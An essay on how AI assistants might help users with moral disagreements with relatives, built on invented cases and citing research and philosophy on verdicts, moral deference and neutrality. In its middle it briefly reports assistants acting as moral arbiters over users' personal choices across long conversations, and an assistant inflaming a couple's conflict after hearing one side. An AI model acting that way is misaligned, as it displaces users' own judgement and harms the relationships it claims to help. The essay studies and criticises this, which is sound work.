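# How AI assistants should help users through moral disagreements with people close to them

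## What users ask for when they disagree morally with someone close

People now often take moral disagreements with a parent, partner, sibling or friend to an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. They describe the quarrel, perhaps paste in texts from it, and ask for help. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analyzed a million conversations with the company's assistant. Users asked for guidance on a personal decision in about 6% of them, and 12% of those conversations concerned relationships.

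Some quarrels rest on a contested moral question, meaning one on which informed, well-meaning people differ, while many others are only about who was rude to whom. Three invented cases serve as examples from here on.

Tom is raising his five-year-old daughter as a vegetarian because he thinks it's wrong to kill animals for food. His parents look after her on Saturdays and openly serve her what they used to serve him, mostly chicken and sausages.

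Daniel left his parents' church in his twenties. He now has a baby son, and his parents want the boy baptised. They have offered to arrange everything, so Daniel would only have to turn up.

Lena's mother has dementia. Lena provides most of her care and now thinks her mother should move into a care home. Her brother Marco believes that he and Lena promised to keep their mother at home, and that the promise still stands.

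Each dispute is about somebody who can say little or nothing in it: a small child, a baby, a woman losing her memory.

### Five requests

Suppose Daniel opens a chat after a bad phone call with his parents. He could want any of five things.

| Request | What Daniel might type | What would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict | Am I wrong to refuse? | A statement about who is right or what he ought to do |
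| A plan | They're coming on Sunday and they'll bring it up again. How do I handle it? | Steps, and likely objections |
| A drafted message | Write my mother a text that says no without starting a war. | Words he can send |
| An explanation of the other person | They know I don't believe. Why does it matter so much to them? | An account of what baptism means to people like his parents |
| A hearing | My father hung up on me. I feel sick. | Attention, and no advice yet |

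Some users want a verdict, meaning any statement by the assistant about who is right or what ought to be done. For *From Content to Strategy* (2026), Wan and Hwang interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had used AI for advice on dealing with other people. Several had turned to AI because their friends always took their side. One student sometimes wondered whether she had done something wrong, wanted "an objective answer", and thought only AI would give her one. A participant in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), a study of young adults in the United States, asked a chatbot to assess an argument he had been in. It told him he was in the wrong, and he accepted that he had to apologise.

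Having AI write apologies and break-up texts is common enough that TIME (2026) has reported on it. Wan and Hwang's interviewees were warier. With friends, partners and family, they mostly took general direction from the AI but used their own words, because the AI's wording sounded machine-written. There is some reason for their caution. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a small number of users who regretted sending AI-written messages because the messages didn't feel like their own.

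Many people want AI to explain the other person. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *ASIDE*, surveyed 90 young adults in romantic relationships. Among those who had used AI after a conflict, 55.9% had used it to infer what the other person was thinking or doing, and 64.4% for emotional relief (respondents could give more than one purpose). One of Wan and Hwang's interviewees had lost all her money to a scammer while living away from home, and her parents' reaction felt like blame. The AI suggested that they were probably worried. The AI didn't know her parents, so this was a guess that she could check only by talking to them. She did, and the tension eased.

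An assistant that misunderstands what a user is asking for can spoil an otherwise decent answer. In one conversation in *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (2026), a man caught between his mother and his wife asked how to handle the conflict, and GPT-5.4 responded with sympathy and a question. After he asked what use the question was, the model advised him to talk to the two women separately and make clear who has which role in the family, and it suggested wording for each conversation. When he worried that his mother would still call him unfilial, it softened the wording and told him to aim at setting a boundary, since he might never persuade her. GPT-4o, an older model, also started badly with a very similar user and never recovered.

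Assistants can also make the opposite mistake and advise a user who is venting, as in a test scenario from *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026). A grown son complains that his mother gives his sister cash but tells him to "figure it out", and that she hung up when he raised it. GPT-4.1 sympathised and offered to keep listening, and the AI graders gave it 9.0 for restraint in advising. GPT-5 also sympathised, but then coached him on how to confront her, and scored 3.5.

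The assistant has to work out which request it has received, and the wording often doesn't make this clear. "Am I in the wrong?" can ask for a ruling or for comfort. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) took 50 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They asked one group of crowdworkers what the writer wanted from other people, and another group what they would expect if they put the same question to an AI. With a human audience, 68% of the answers were reassurance or empathy, and the rest were information. With an AI, the figure fell to 54%, which is still more than half. The language models in the study leaned heavily towards assuming that users wanted validation, which fits the human audience better than the AI one. But an assistant that always took Daniel's question as a request for a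 ruling would misread many people who ask it, and it can avoid this by asking him what he wants.

A request for help in deciding is also easy to confuse with a request for a verdict. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a set of test questions for advice-giving models, includes one from a parent of two who has fought with their partner every day for six months and asks whether to try couples therapy or separate. The answer "Only you can decide" fails. An answer passes if it gives criteria, such as whether the fights follow a pattern that the couple could fix, and signs that would favour one course or the other. The model can do this without saying what the couple should do.

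### What kind of dispute it is

Quarrels that look moral usually involve other kinds of disagreement too. Whether a vegetarian diet is safe for a five-year-old is a factual question, and a paediatrician or dietitian who knows what this child eats can answer it. If Tom's parents serve her meat because they fear she is anaemic, a blood test may help more than any argument about animals. Tom and his parents might also agree about everything to do with meat and still disagree about who sets the rules in the grandparents' kitchen. Some conduct is clearly wrong, and no informed, well-meaning person would defend it, such as a grandparent feeding a child something she is allergic to in order to prove a point. Coercion and neglect are also clear wrongs, and need to be handled differently.

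A rough way to sort these disputes is to ask what would end them. If better information would end the dispute, it is factual. If accepting that one person has the final say would end it, it is about authority. If both sides have the same facts and agree on who decides, but each still thinks the other is making a moral mistake that a decent person could make, the moral question is contested. The test is rough because people hold on to factual claims for moral reasons. Marco may insist his mother is fine at home because he thinks moving her would be a betrayal.

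Lena might ask, "Is it wrong to put Mum in a home when we promised not to?" Much of that question is factual. It depends on whether her mother is safe at night, how fast the illness is moving, how many hours of paid help the family could afford, whether a decent home has a free place, what exactly the two of them promised, and whether they promised it before the diagnosis. Marco's motives are also a factual matter. If Lena asks whether he just feels guilty for doing less and the assistant says yes, it has made a claim about his feelings that may be false. Sharma and colleagues distinguish this sort of error, a distorted belief about reality, from cases where a user hands a value judgement over to the AI.

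They also have to settle who decides. Their mother may still be able to say what she wants, and if so her answer comes first. If she can't, much depends on any document she signed while she could, and on the law where she lives. Whether the sibling who does most of the caring should have more say is both a question of authority and a moral question.

The remaining questions are moral. Is a promise still binding when keeping it has become far harder than anyone foresaw? How much of her own life must Lena give up? Can Marco fairly hold her to a promise when she does most of the work of keeping it? The division of care seldom depends only on who happens to live nearby. *Relational Responsibility* cites research from Norway in which elderly women received 34% more formal care if they had a son than if they had a daughter, because care managers assumed that daughters would do the work.

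### Why thoughtful people differ

Most people think parents should decide how to bring up their children, including what they eat. Tom can appeal to that and to his conscience, since he objects to the killing and not to the taste. His parents can appeal to family tradition. They cooked these meals for him and see nothing wrong with them, and feeding their granddaughter is a good part of how they love her. Whether Tom is right about animals doesn't settle who should give way. Someone could agree with him and still say he should allow a Saturday sausage, or think him quite wrong and still say his parents should do as he asks.

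Daniel can appeal to parental authority too, and to a limit on what children owe their parents. Simon Keller's *Filial duty* (2009) treats duties to parents as special duties, ones we don't have to just anyone, such as taking in a parent who is old or sick. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Filial Obligation*, Keller thinks these duties don't include following a particular religion, because they must leave people reasonable control over their own lives. This helps Daniel less than he might hope, because his parents want a rite for the baby and aren't asking him to believe anything. They may think the child's soul depends on it, in which case baptism is as much a matter of conscience for them as for him. If Daniel regards baptism as an empty ceremony, it is fair to ask why he won't put up with an hour of it for their sake. He could reasonably object if the service required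 him to make vows he doesn't mean.

Philosophers have written more about cases like Lena's than about the others, mostly on where the duties of grown children come from. According to the debt theory, children must repay the time, money and energy their parents spent on them, regardless of what the parents need or how much the children are able to give. Hardly anyone defends the theory in this simple form, since parents are obliged to feed and house their children anyway, and a baby never agreed to a loan. Dogan, Taneska and colleagues (2024) add in *On dementia, duties, and daughters* that nobody can calculate the value of years of comfort, so nobody could tell when the debt was repaid.

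In *What Do Grown Children Owe Their Parents?*, Jane English (1992) argued that grown children owe their parents nothing, but ought to do for them what friends do for each other. She thought that freely made sacrifices tend to create love rather than debt, and that what children should do depends on need, ability and the current state of the relationship. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of billionaires who have spent $200,000 on their daughter's education. On the debt theory she must pay it back, while on the friendship theory she should ring them on their birthdays but need not pay for care they can easily afford.

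Keller objects that children, unlike friends, can't drift away without blame. English accepted that the duties fade when the relationship does, which her critics take as a reason to reject the theory. *Filial Duties* (2016) still defends a similar view, basing our weightiest obligations to parents on present intimacy, where there is any. Dementia poses a problem for this view. Lena's mother may soon not know who Lena is, and it is unclear how much intimacy would then remain to support Lena's obligations.

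On the gratitude theory, the duty is owed for the parents' past goodwill, so it survives both estrangement and memory loss. Fred Berger, one of the philosophers behind the theory, held that gratitude can't require anyone to give up broad control over their own life, and Lena could cite that in her defence. But, as Brynn Welch argues, the theory gives little guidance, since it might require sending flowers or paying nursing fees. Even a duty to visit needs further argument when the parent no longer recognises the visitor. *‘I am your son, mother’* points out that one has to show that the parent's sacrifices create a duty of gratitude, that showing gratitude properly means protecting the parent from loneliness, and that only visits would do that.

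Keller's own proposal is the special goods theory. A special good is something the parent can get from nobody, or almost nobody, but the child. The child ought to provide one if the parent needs it, the child is able to provide it, and the parent has given the child special goods in the past or gives them now. Dogan and colleagues take this to mean that children have no duty to nurse their parents, because professionals can do the nursing, though they can't replace the pleasure of a child's visit. They fault the theory for ignoring places where there are no professionals. Their case comes from North Macedonia, where a frail man was looking after his wife, who had advanced dementia. No services could relieve him, and a visiting health team ended up telephoning three daughters who had not been involved.

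The objection looks weaker than they suggest. Keller defines a special good as one that almost no one else can provide, so, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, long-term care becomes a special good in a society that doesn't offer it. On this theory, Lena's duty depends on whether a decent home has a place. If one does, she and Marco mainly owe their mother their company. Welch raises a better objection. Keller ties the duty to a reciprocal relationship, but a mother with dementia can give nothing back. If the giving has to be mutual and ongoing, her children's duties would lapse just when she needs them most.

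None of this settles the quarrel, partly because Marco is relying on a promise rather than on any of the four theories. A promise to a neighbour would bind him too. The person who received a promise can normally release the people who made it, but their mother may no longer be able to.

### How this differs from public moral debate

Assistants also get abstract questions about meat and baptism. A student who asks whether it is wrong to eat animals isn't describing a particular person, and the answer doesn't affect a relationship. Tom is asking about his mother, and he will leave his daughter with her again next Saturday. His mother is the absent party, the relative, partner or friend whom the user disagrees with and who is not in the conversation. The assistant has only a one-sided account, a description of the dispute by one of the people in it.

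The one-sidedness matters more for some answers than for others. With only Lena's account, an assistant can discuss whether a promise can lapse when circumstances change, but not whether Marco is being selfish. In a similar example from Anthropic, Claude should avoid agreeing that a partner is "definitely gaslighting" a user after hearing only the user's side. Pasting in the whole message exchange doesn't solve this because, as Zhang and colleagues note, a chat log leaves out tone, hesitation and everything people typed and deleted.

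Sometimes the other person in the disagreement uses an AI assistant too. One woman whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed said that her partner's AI, having heard only his side, "kept exaggerating and deepening the conflict". She feared they would end up with two AIs analysing a quarrel instead of two people understanding each other. One of Wan and Hwang's interviewees had a better experience. She was moved almost to tears when she found out that her mother had been asking an AI how to talk to her.

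There are three main views of what the assistant should do in these disagreements. One is that it should say what it thinks about the moral question and why, as a frank friend would. Another is that it should stay neutral, setting out the considerations and positions fairly without giving a verdict. The third is that it should help the user towards moral empathy, which means understanding why the other person's moral view seems right and important to that person, without having to share it.

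## The case for stating the assistant's own view

When Daniel asks whether he is wrong to refuse the baptism, a frank friend would answer him. If the friend thought he was being stubborn, they would say so. If the friend instead went through what baptism means to different people and finished with "only you can know", Daniel would suspect that the friend had an opinion and was keeping it from him.

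Evasion can also mislead. A reply to Lena that lists four reasons for the care home and four against it suggests that the two sides are about equal. If the model would clearly favor one side when pressed, the list gives her the wrong idea of its assessment. The list may also leave her view unchanged, because she has been going over her own reasons for weeks and will probably find those the most convincing. Some people turn to AI to avoid just having their own view confirmed, like Wan and Hwang's interviewees whose friends always took their side.

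An assistant that leaves out its verdict still conveys an opinion through which considerations it mentions, in what order and at what length. One answer to Lena might open with her exhaustion and her mother's safety at night, and mention the promise only in the last line. Another might open with the promise and her mother's fear of institutions. Each would push her toward a different decision. If the assistant writes "I think the promise no longer binds you", she can ask why or object that it has misunderstood what she promised, which is harder to do when only the order of the considerations conveys the opinion.

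Honesty alone doesn't require an assistant to give a verdict, though. An assistant that writes "I'd rather not say who is right, but I can help you think it through" hasn't deceived anybody. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values the company wants the model to have, allows something similar for tasks. Claude may decline to help, but it must say that it is declining and must not present a deliberately weaker answer as its best, according to a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. So honesty rules out disguising an opinion or pretending that the two sides are tied. The argument for giving a verdict instead of openly declining has to be that a verdict is more useful to a person who asked for one.

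### Whether there is a view to state

All this assumes that the model has an opinion to withhold. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of describing AI in human terms, points out that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and have no single stable standpoint. A model asked to reply as a Catholic priest and then as a secular humanist could fluently give Daniel two opposite verdicts. According to *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026), people who ask a model for a moral judgement are implicitly treating it as human, and earlier studies have linked that habit to overreliance and to being easier to manipulate. An answer that begins "I think" may encourage people to treat the model as human.

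One reply is that it doesn't matter what the model believes. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) describes a biologist whose colleague jokes, whenever she is writing a paper, that she has messed up the statistics. One day the joke makes her think back, and she finds a real mistake that the colleague knew nothing about. Lena can likewise check whether a reason is good without first settling what goes on inside the model. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a master's thesis in philosophy, similarly proposes that we treat an AI, where appropriate, as if it were a human giving testimony.

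This reply weakens the honesty argument, because if the assistant's words don't express a belief, it isn't hiding one when it keeps quiet.

A better reply uses a less demanding definition of a view. For Lena's purposes, a model has a view if it gives the same answer when the wording changes, when she objects without offering a new reason, and when Marco tells the story instead of her. An answer that stable is worth disclosing, perhaps as "my assessment" to avoid implying that the model has personal experience of caring for parents. If the answer depends on who tells the story, "I think" is misleading, and it is more honest to tell Lena that the model can't settle the question. Developers can test whether a given model's answers are stable in these ways.

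### When to give it, and how firmly

The most modest version of the view is that the assistant should give a verdict only when the user asks for one. If Daniel asks, "Am I wrong to refuse?", the assistant should answer once it is clear that he wants a verdict and not reassurance. When he only asks for a text to his mother, it should write the text without judging his refusal.

In a bolder version of this view, the assistant also speaks up unasked when the user is about to do wrong. This is most plausible when the wrong is clear. Suppose Tom wants a message telling his parents that a paediatrician has forbidden meat, when none has. A decent friend would object to the lie before helping with the wording. Speaking up is much harder to justify on a contested moral question. If Daniel asks for a kind way to say no and the assistant replies that an hour in church would be a very small sacrifice,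 it has reopened a decision he had made and hadn't asked about.

Sharma and colleagues describe a group of conversations in which Claude took this too far, acting as a moral arbiter on users' spending, dating, careers and other personal choices, sometimes for more than 200 exchanges. It told users what they "should" and "must" do without directing them back to their own values. They replied "you're right" and "I'll do it", and often adopted its moral language. These users kept asking whether they were doing the right thing, so a rule of answering only when asked wouldn't have protected them.

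A conditional verdict is a way of stating a view, and it fits either version. The assistant says what it thinks "if it happened as you describe", and how confident it is. Suppose Lena asks whether it is wrong to put her mother in a care home after promising not to. She adds that her mother has twice walked out of the house at night, and that the family can't afford a night carer. The assistant might reply as follows.

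| The reply, sentence by sentence | What the sentence does |
|---|---|
| If she is leaving the house at night and you can't get anyone to be there, I don't think it's wrong to move her. | Answers the question, and ties the answer to two facts that Lena and Marco can check |
| I take the point of your promise to have been that she'd be safe and cared for by people who love her, and home may no longer give her that. | Gives the reason, so that Lena can reject it if the promise meant something else |
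| If a door alarm or a few paid nights a week would keep her safe, I'd say you should try that first. | Names what would change the verdict |
| I'm fairly confident about the safety part, but much less sure how far your own exhaustion should count against a promise, and thoughtful people disagree about that. | States confidence separately for the easier and the harder question |
| I've only heard this from you, so I can't say whether Marco is being unfair. | Refuses a judgement that a one-sided account can't support |
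| Can your mother still tell you what she wants? | Asks about the person whose wishes come first, and whose answer could overturn everything above |

Stating the view in this form has a practical advantage if Lena shows the reply to her brother, Marco. He can respond that their mother wandered only in the week she had an infection, which he and Lena can check, instead of attacking the assistant or Lena for consulting it.

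A conditional verdict can also go wrong. Lena might remember the verdict but forget the conditions, and tell Marco that even the AI thinks the move is fine. Or the assistant might add so many conditions that the verdict amounts to "if you're right, you're right". A conditional verdict is useful when it depends on two or three factual claims that could well be false.

### Moral deference

Suppose Lena reads the reply, feels relieved and signs the papers. If she believes the move is right only because the assistant said so, she is showing moral deference, which is adopting a moral belief because someone else holds it, without seeing the reasons for oneself. Robert Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagined a phone app that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions. Relying on the map app seems reasonable, but relying on the moral app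 seems wrong to many people, including Howell. He thinks it would still seem wrong if moral questions had true answers and some people knew them.

In *Moral Testimony*, the philosopher Alison Hills (2013) attributes the unease to what people miss when they defer. She discusses "pure" moral testimony, which is a moral claim with no reasons attached. Trusting it can give us moral knowledge, but usually not moral understanding, which she describes as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why an act is right can follow an explanation of why it is right and give one in her own words. She can also reason from the reasons to the conclusion and back, and do the same in a similar but different case.

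Lena will need those abilities soon. If her mother is still miserable a month after the move, Lena will have to work out whether the reasons for the move still hold, and "it isn't wrong" won't help her do that. Hills also thinks that an act has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives the correct change just because someone told him to acts rightly, but his act has no moral worth, and the same would be true of Lena's if she relied only on the assistant's verdict.

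Hills concludes that trusting bare moral testimony is typically less than ideal. She doesn't object to taking advice or talking a problem through, and she allows that children, and adults with badly biased judgement, may do better to trust someone else. *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a short reply to her work, accepts that trusting bare testimony is typically less than ideal but denies that this makes it bad, or that we would understand more by ignoring reliable testimony.

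An assistant that gives its reasons, as the sample reply does, only partly meets the objection. The testimony is no longer pure, but Lena could skim the reasons and still believe the verdict on trust. Hills (2019), in *Moral testimony: transmission versus propagation*, separates passing on second-hand knowledge from teaching that leads the learner to first-hand knowledge. Stated reasons make the second possible but don't guarantee it. Understanding is more like a skill, so Lena has to practise it. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* is more hopeful, and argues that testimony can be a source of moral understanding when it is cooperative rather than mainly deferential.

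In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested how an AI adviser's reasons affect people's responses to its advice. They gave 663 people in the UK everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep an agreement to sell an old laptop to your uncle for $200 after finding that you could get $300 online. The adviser always recommended the selfish option. Some participants saw good reasons for it, some saw only the recommendation and a neutral restatement of the dilemma, and some saw absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated. Good reasons were no more persuasive than the recommendation alone, which moved answers about 7 points towards selfishness. Absurd reasons moved them about 7 points the other way. The researchers concluded that people accept such advice if it looks good enough.

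This weakens the hope that reasons would turn deference into understanding, but it doesn't settle the matter. The reason to sell the laptop online is an extra $100, which everyone who had read the dilemma already knew. Lena, by contrast, may never have asked herself what the promise was for. Also, the researchers measured how far people's answers moved, whereas Hills would want to know whether people could explain their answers afterwards.

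An assistant could give Lena some practice by asking how she would put the reason to Marco, or whether she'd think the same if her mother had asked for the promise after the diagnosis, knowing what was coming. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai recommend this kind of questioning. They want "inspiration machines", which help people make up their own minds, instead of "authority machines", which issue advice for people to follow. An assistant that states its opinion can still be an inspiration machine, as long as the user thinks the opinion over and decides whether to accept it.

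Sarah McGrath is more accepting of deference than Hills. In a summary of her book *Moral Knowledge*, McGrath (2023) argues that we absorb much of our moral knowledge from the people around us, and that the fact that someone else holds a moral view can be a good reason to adopt it. She thinks relying on a moral expert is odd because the evidence is opaque, meaning it indicates that a claim is true without showing why. Like Hills, she thinks a person with only such evidence can't do the right thing for the reasons that make it right. The person also can't give others the reasons they expect from anyone with a moral opinion.

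This last problem is the most pressing in a family quarrel. Marco will ask why the promise no longer counts, and "the assistant said so" would be a terrible answer.

McGrath also explains why moral experts are hard to identify. We usually have no independent way of checking someone's moral judgement, so we tend to credit people with good judgement when they agree with us. Lena would trust an assistant more after it had taken her side a few times, whether or not its judgement was good.

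Whether Lena's deference is troubling depends partly on what she takes from the assistant. Howell sees little wrong with relying on someone for the facts behind a moral view, such as how dementia progresses. He is a bit more troubled when a person asks what her own values together imply in a hard case. For example, a believer who values both honesty and honouring her parents might ask a priest whether to tell them a comforting lie. The worst case for him is taking on a new value simply because someone else holds it. Lena would be doing this if she had always thought promises to parents were absolute and came to believe, because an AI told her so, that carers may put themselves first. The assistant can lower the risk by asking what she values and reasoning from there. But Landes, Voinea and Uszkai object that an adviser built on the user's own values doesn't push the user to question them.

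David Enoch gives the strongest defence of deference, which focuses on the people who might be wronged. He argues in *Moral Deference* that, other things being equal, we ought to minimise the risk of acting wrongly, so deferring to a moral expert is sometimes admirable and even required. This is a strong objection to Hills in Lena's case, because her mother will have to live with any mistake. If Lena ignored a better judge in order to exercise her own moral understanding, she would be risking harm to her mother for the sake of her own moral development.

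The difficulty is finding a "better judge". Paulina Sliwa defends moral testimony in general, but Hills reports her argument that we can't reasonably expect to find a reliable testifier on disputed questions such as eating meat. Whether Lena's promise still binds her is also a disputed question. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains the suspicion of moral deference as suspicion of deferring to an equal. The assistant is less than Lena's equal on questions about her mother, since it knows only what Lena has typed. Enoch's argument therefore supports listening to an assistant about Tom's lie much more than about Lena's promise.

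Lena still has some reason to ask an outsider, because she is worn out and would like to hear the verdict that frees her. Hills cites Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it, and who should have taken women's word for it when he couldn't see it himself. A tired carer may be a similarly poor judge of what she owes. Whether an AI is the right outsider depends on how reliable models' moral verdicts are, and on whether they favour the person asking.

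In *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, Jonathan Knutzen takes a position between Hills and Enoch that suits Lena's case well. He agrees with Enoch that refusing to defer can be reckless, but he thinks that only urgent decisions call for deference, and that what sustains a moral belief matters more than how we acquire it. If the home will hold a place only until Friday, Lena may have to act on the best advice she can get and think it through afterwards. If there is no deadline, she can keep thinking before she decides. Either way, if she moves her mother, she should eventually have her own reasons for believing it was right, rather than still relying on an AI's opinion.

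Jones and Schroeter (2014) add that deliberating well with someone can require limited moral deference, and that trusting oneself too much can disrupt the deliberation. Lena has to deliberate with Marco. If she is going to give weight to a judgement whose reasons she can't fully see, his deserves it more than the assistant's, because he made the promise with her and knows their mother.

### The same opinion in millions of households

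A friend who gives Lena bad advice affects one family, but an AI model gives its opinion to everyone who asks. If the model slightly favours the carer's freedom, it does so with every family, and over time fewer people might hold Marco's view.

The assistant's lean probably favours some cultures over others. In *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, Alan Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor on leave who works at Anthropic, calls the values in Claude's constitution "aggressively" Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. He points to the weight the constitution gives to autonomy and individual wellbeing, whereas many ethical traditions put family or community first. This difference is close to what Lena and Marco disagree about.

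Deferring to an assistant could also make it harder for communities to correct their moral mistakes. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai cite Iskra Fileva's argument that we owe it to our community to use our own moral judgement, because people are more likely to reach the truth by working on it together than by deferring to an authority. If a thousand people adopt one model's opinion, their agreement is hardly better evidence than the model's opinion alone.

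This objection also applies partly to neutrality. A model that gives every family the same considerations in the same order also spreads one way of seeing the problem, and people are less likely to notice. Conditional verdicts make the advice somewhat less uniform, because a family with a night carer gets a different answer from a family without one, but the model still weighs safety against promises in the same way for everyone. It helps if the assistant says that thoughtful people disagree and gives the best reason on the other side. For Lena, that reason might be that people ask for promises like this one because they expect them to become hard to keep.

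How much people's moral views would narrow depends on how strongly models influence them and for how long. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) examines whether the influence persists for weeks. The objection is strongest against volunteering views on contested questions, because the model would then be giving its opinion to people who never asked for it. Rozenshtein expects developers around the world to train models on different values, which would restore some variety but would also let Lena and Marco each choose an assistant that already agrees with them.

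## The case for staying neutral

Lena and Marco would have less reason to pick rival assistants if both could use one that sided with neither. Such an assistant could still tell Lena how dementia usually progresses and help her plan for whatever she decided.

Lena's family has to live with the decision. If her mother stays at home, Lena looks after her at night. If her mother moves, Lena has to face Marco at Christmas. An assistant that advises her badly faces no consequences and probably never learns how things turned out. So the decision isn't the assistant's to make, though it isn't necessarily Lena's alone, because it affects her mother and Marco too.

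The assistant has also heard only one side. It "rarely knows the user's full situation", according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay on the company's rules for its models. A conditional verdict ("if she is leaving the house at night, I don't think it's wrong") accounts only for missing facts the assistant can think of. Perhaps the mother asked for the promise after watching her own sister die in a bad care home, and Lena left that out because she has heard the story so often.

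Moral and religious traditions also differ on what is right. The American family therapist William Doherty writes in *Keeping or Ending Commitments*, an excerpt from his book *The Ethical Lives of Clients*, that some cultures see moving a parent into a care home as cruel, while others see it as loving if the time is right. An assistant that gave Lena a verdict would have to favour one of these views. Rozenshtein likens the "professional reticence" that Anthropic asks of Claude on contested political and social questions to the liberalism of John Rawls, a philosopher who looked for principles that citizens with very different world views could all accept. A model that may talk to the aunt, the priest and Daniel on the same evening is in some ways more like a public institution than a relative, who would not be expected to be neutral about baptism.

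The last argument is that an AI company lacks the standing to guide people on moral questions. Daniel's parents accept their priest's word on baptism because they belong to his church, and Daniel might accept a friend's because they have known each other for twenty years. A software company has no such relationship with any of them. OpenAI's rules tell its models to take no stance on moral questions by default. OpenAI also does not train them to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, for the related reason that it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

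The argument from standing is weak when the user has asked for a verdict. If Daniel asked a stranger on a train, the stranger would not need standing to reply. The argument is much stronger when a model volunteers its opinion, or when people take its opinion as a ruling.

### Three things called neutrality

People who want a "neutral" assistant may want it to give no verdict, to treat each position fairly, or to leave the user's values unchanged. An assistant can do one of these and fail at another, as four possible replies to Lena show.

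| Reply to Lena | Withholds a verdict? | Gives each position a fair hearing? | Leaves her values unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only you can decide." | Yes | No, neither position gets any hearing | Yes |
| A page on carer burnout and one line on the promise, with no conclusion | Yes | No | Probably not |
| The best case for each side, then "on balance I'd move her" | No | Yes | Perhaps not |
| The best case for each side and no conclusion, after which she thinks the promise matters more than she did before | Yes | Yes | No |

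The last reply hardly seems a failure, since Lena read a fair account of her brother's position and changed her mind a little, as people do after a good conversation. An assistant that had to leave her values unchanged could tell her little of importance. The real worry is that an assistant might change her values without her noticing, or in a way she would object to if she noticed.

Withholding a verdict is the easiest part of neutrality to practice and to check, which may be why "neutral" so often means only that. The version of neutrality worth defending also includes giving each side a fair hearing, which is difficult.

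### A neutral reply to Daniel

Suppose Daniel asks whether he is wrong to refuse the baptism, and makes clear that he wants an answer and not comfort. A neutral assistant might write:

> Thoughtful people disagree about this, so I'll set out what's at stake and leave the decision to you. You'd be making vows you don't believe, and how you raise your son is your decision. Your parents may feel that his soul depends on the service, or that without it he'd miss something the family has always shared. It takes about an hour, and he can make up his own mind about religion when he's older. Refusing could strain your relationship with your parents for a long time. Would you like help telling them no or finding a compromise?

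The reply gives no verdict and mentions both sides, but it still favors Daniel in several places. It states his reasons first, as facts, and then presents his parents' reasons as something they "may feel". An assistant writing from the perspective of the parents' church could do the reverse, telling Daniel that baptism would bring his son into the church, although Daniel "may feel" uncomfortable with the vows.

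The phrase "about an hour", by contrast, favours going ahead. It describes what is being asked of Daniel only in terms of time, which makes his refusal look petty if he objects to the vows. The remark that his son can decide later also favours going ahead here, though it could equally be a reason to wait. Either way, it implies that each person chooses his own religion, which Daniel's parents may not accept.

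The sentence about strain mentions a downside of refusing but none of agreeing, such as Daniel's resentment or his parents asking for Sunday school next. This reasoning also favors whoever is more willing to make a scene. If Daniel were the one threatening to break off contact, family peace would be a reason for his parents to back down.

Perhaps the biggest lean is an omission. The baby may well have another parent, and the reply never asks what that parent wants.

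Some of this pushes Daniel towards the church and some away from it, and there is no reason to expect the effects to cancel out. The assistant can easily reword "may feel", but its choice of which considerations to include is harder to fix, because a reply that covered every relevant one would run to pages and Daniel would stop reading. It can at least ask him what it has missed and what his mother would add if she were reading.

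### What counsellors do with their own values

Counsellors have faced this problem for much longer than software companies. Under the American Counseling Association's *ACA Code of Ethics* (2014), they must be aware of their own values and "avoid imposing" them on clients. They should also seek training in areas where they are at risk of doing so, especially if their values clash with the client's goals or are discriminatory. The code lists autonomy, the right to control the direction of one's own life, among the profession's basic principles. The association planned to adopt a revised code in autumn 2026, according to NBCC (2026), which certifies counsellors. The association's draft kept the rule on values word for word.

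Counsellors call the usual technique bracketing. A counsellor who thinks every baby should be baptised notices that belief, sets it aside while she works with Daniel, and starts from what he believes. She doesn't have to give it up, but the American Counseling Association's draft bars her from referring Daniel elsewhere solely because of her own values. The problem reached the American courts in Ward v. Wilbanks, after a trainee refused on religious grounds to counsel a gay client. The equivalent for an AI assistant would be to help Daniel write a warm refusal and, in another chat, help his mother write a warm request.

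An assistant can't set its values aside in quite the same way, though. A counsellor knows roughly which of her beliefs came from her church, and a supervisor can point out others. A model's leanings come from its training, and it may not be able to describe them accurately.

The rule also protects only the client, who here is Daniel. The American Counseling Association makes the client's dignity and welfare a counsellor's primary responsibility. Bracketing keeps the counsellor from pressing her values on Daniel, but it doesn't make her fair to his mother. A counsellor who works entirely from Daniel's values could be less fair to his mother than one who brings in some of her own values.

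### Doherty's criticism

Doherty thinks this happens often. As a young therapist in the 1970s, he saw Mary Ann, a 35-year-old with two small children and a dull marriage, who wanted help deciding whether to leave. He asked what she would gain and lose by leaving and by staying. When she worried about the children, he told her they would be fine if she was happy with her decision. She filed for divorce. In *Couples on the Brink* (2006), an essay in the magazine Psychotherapy Networker, he writes that he treated her decision like a move from a job at Walmart to one at Target. He accepts that divorce may have been her best choice, but he regrets that he counted only her own gains and losses and believed he was being neutral.

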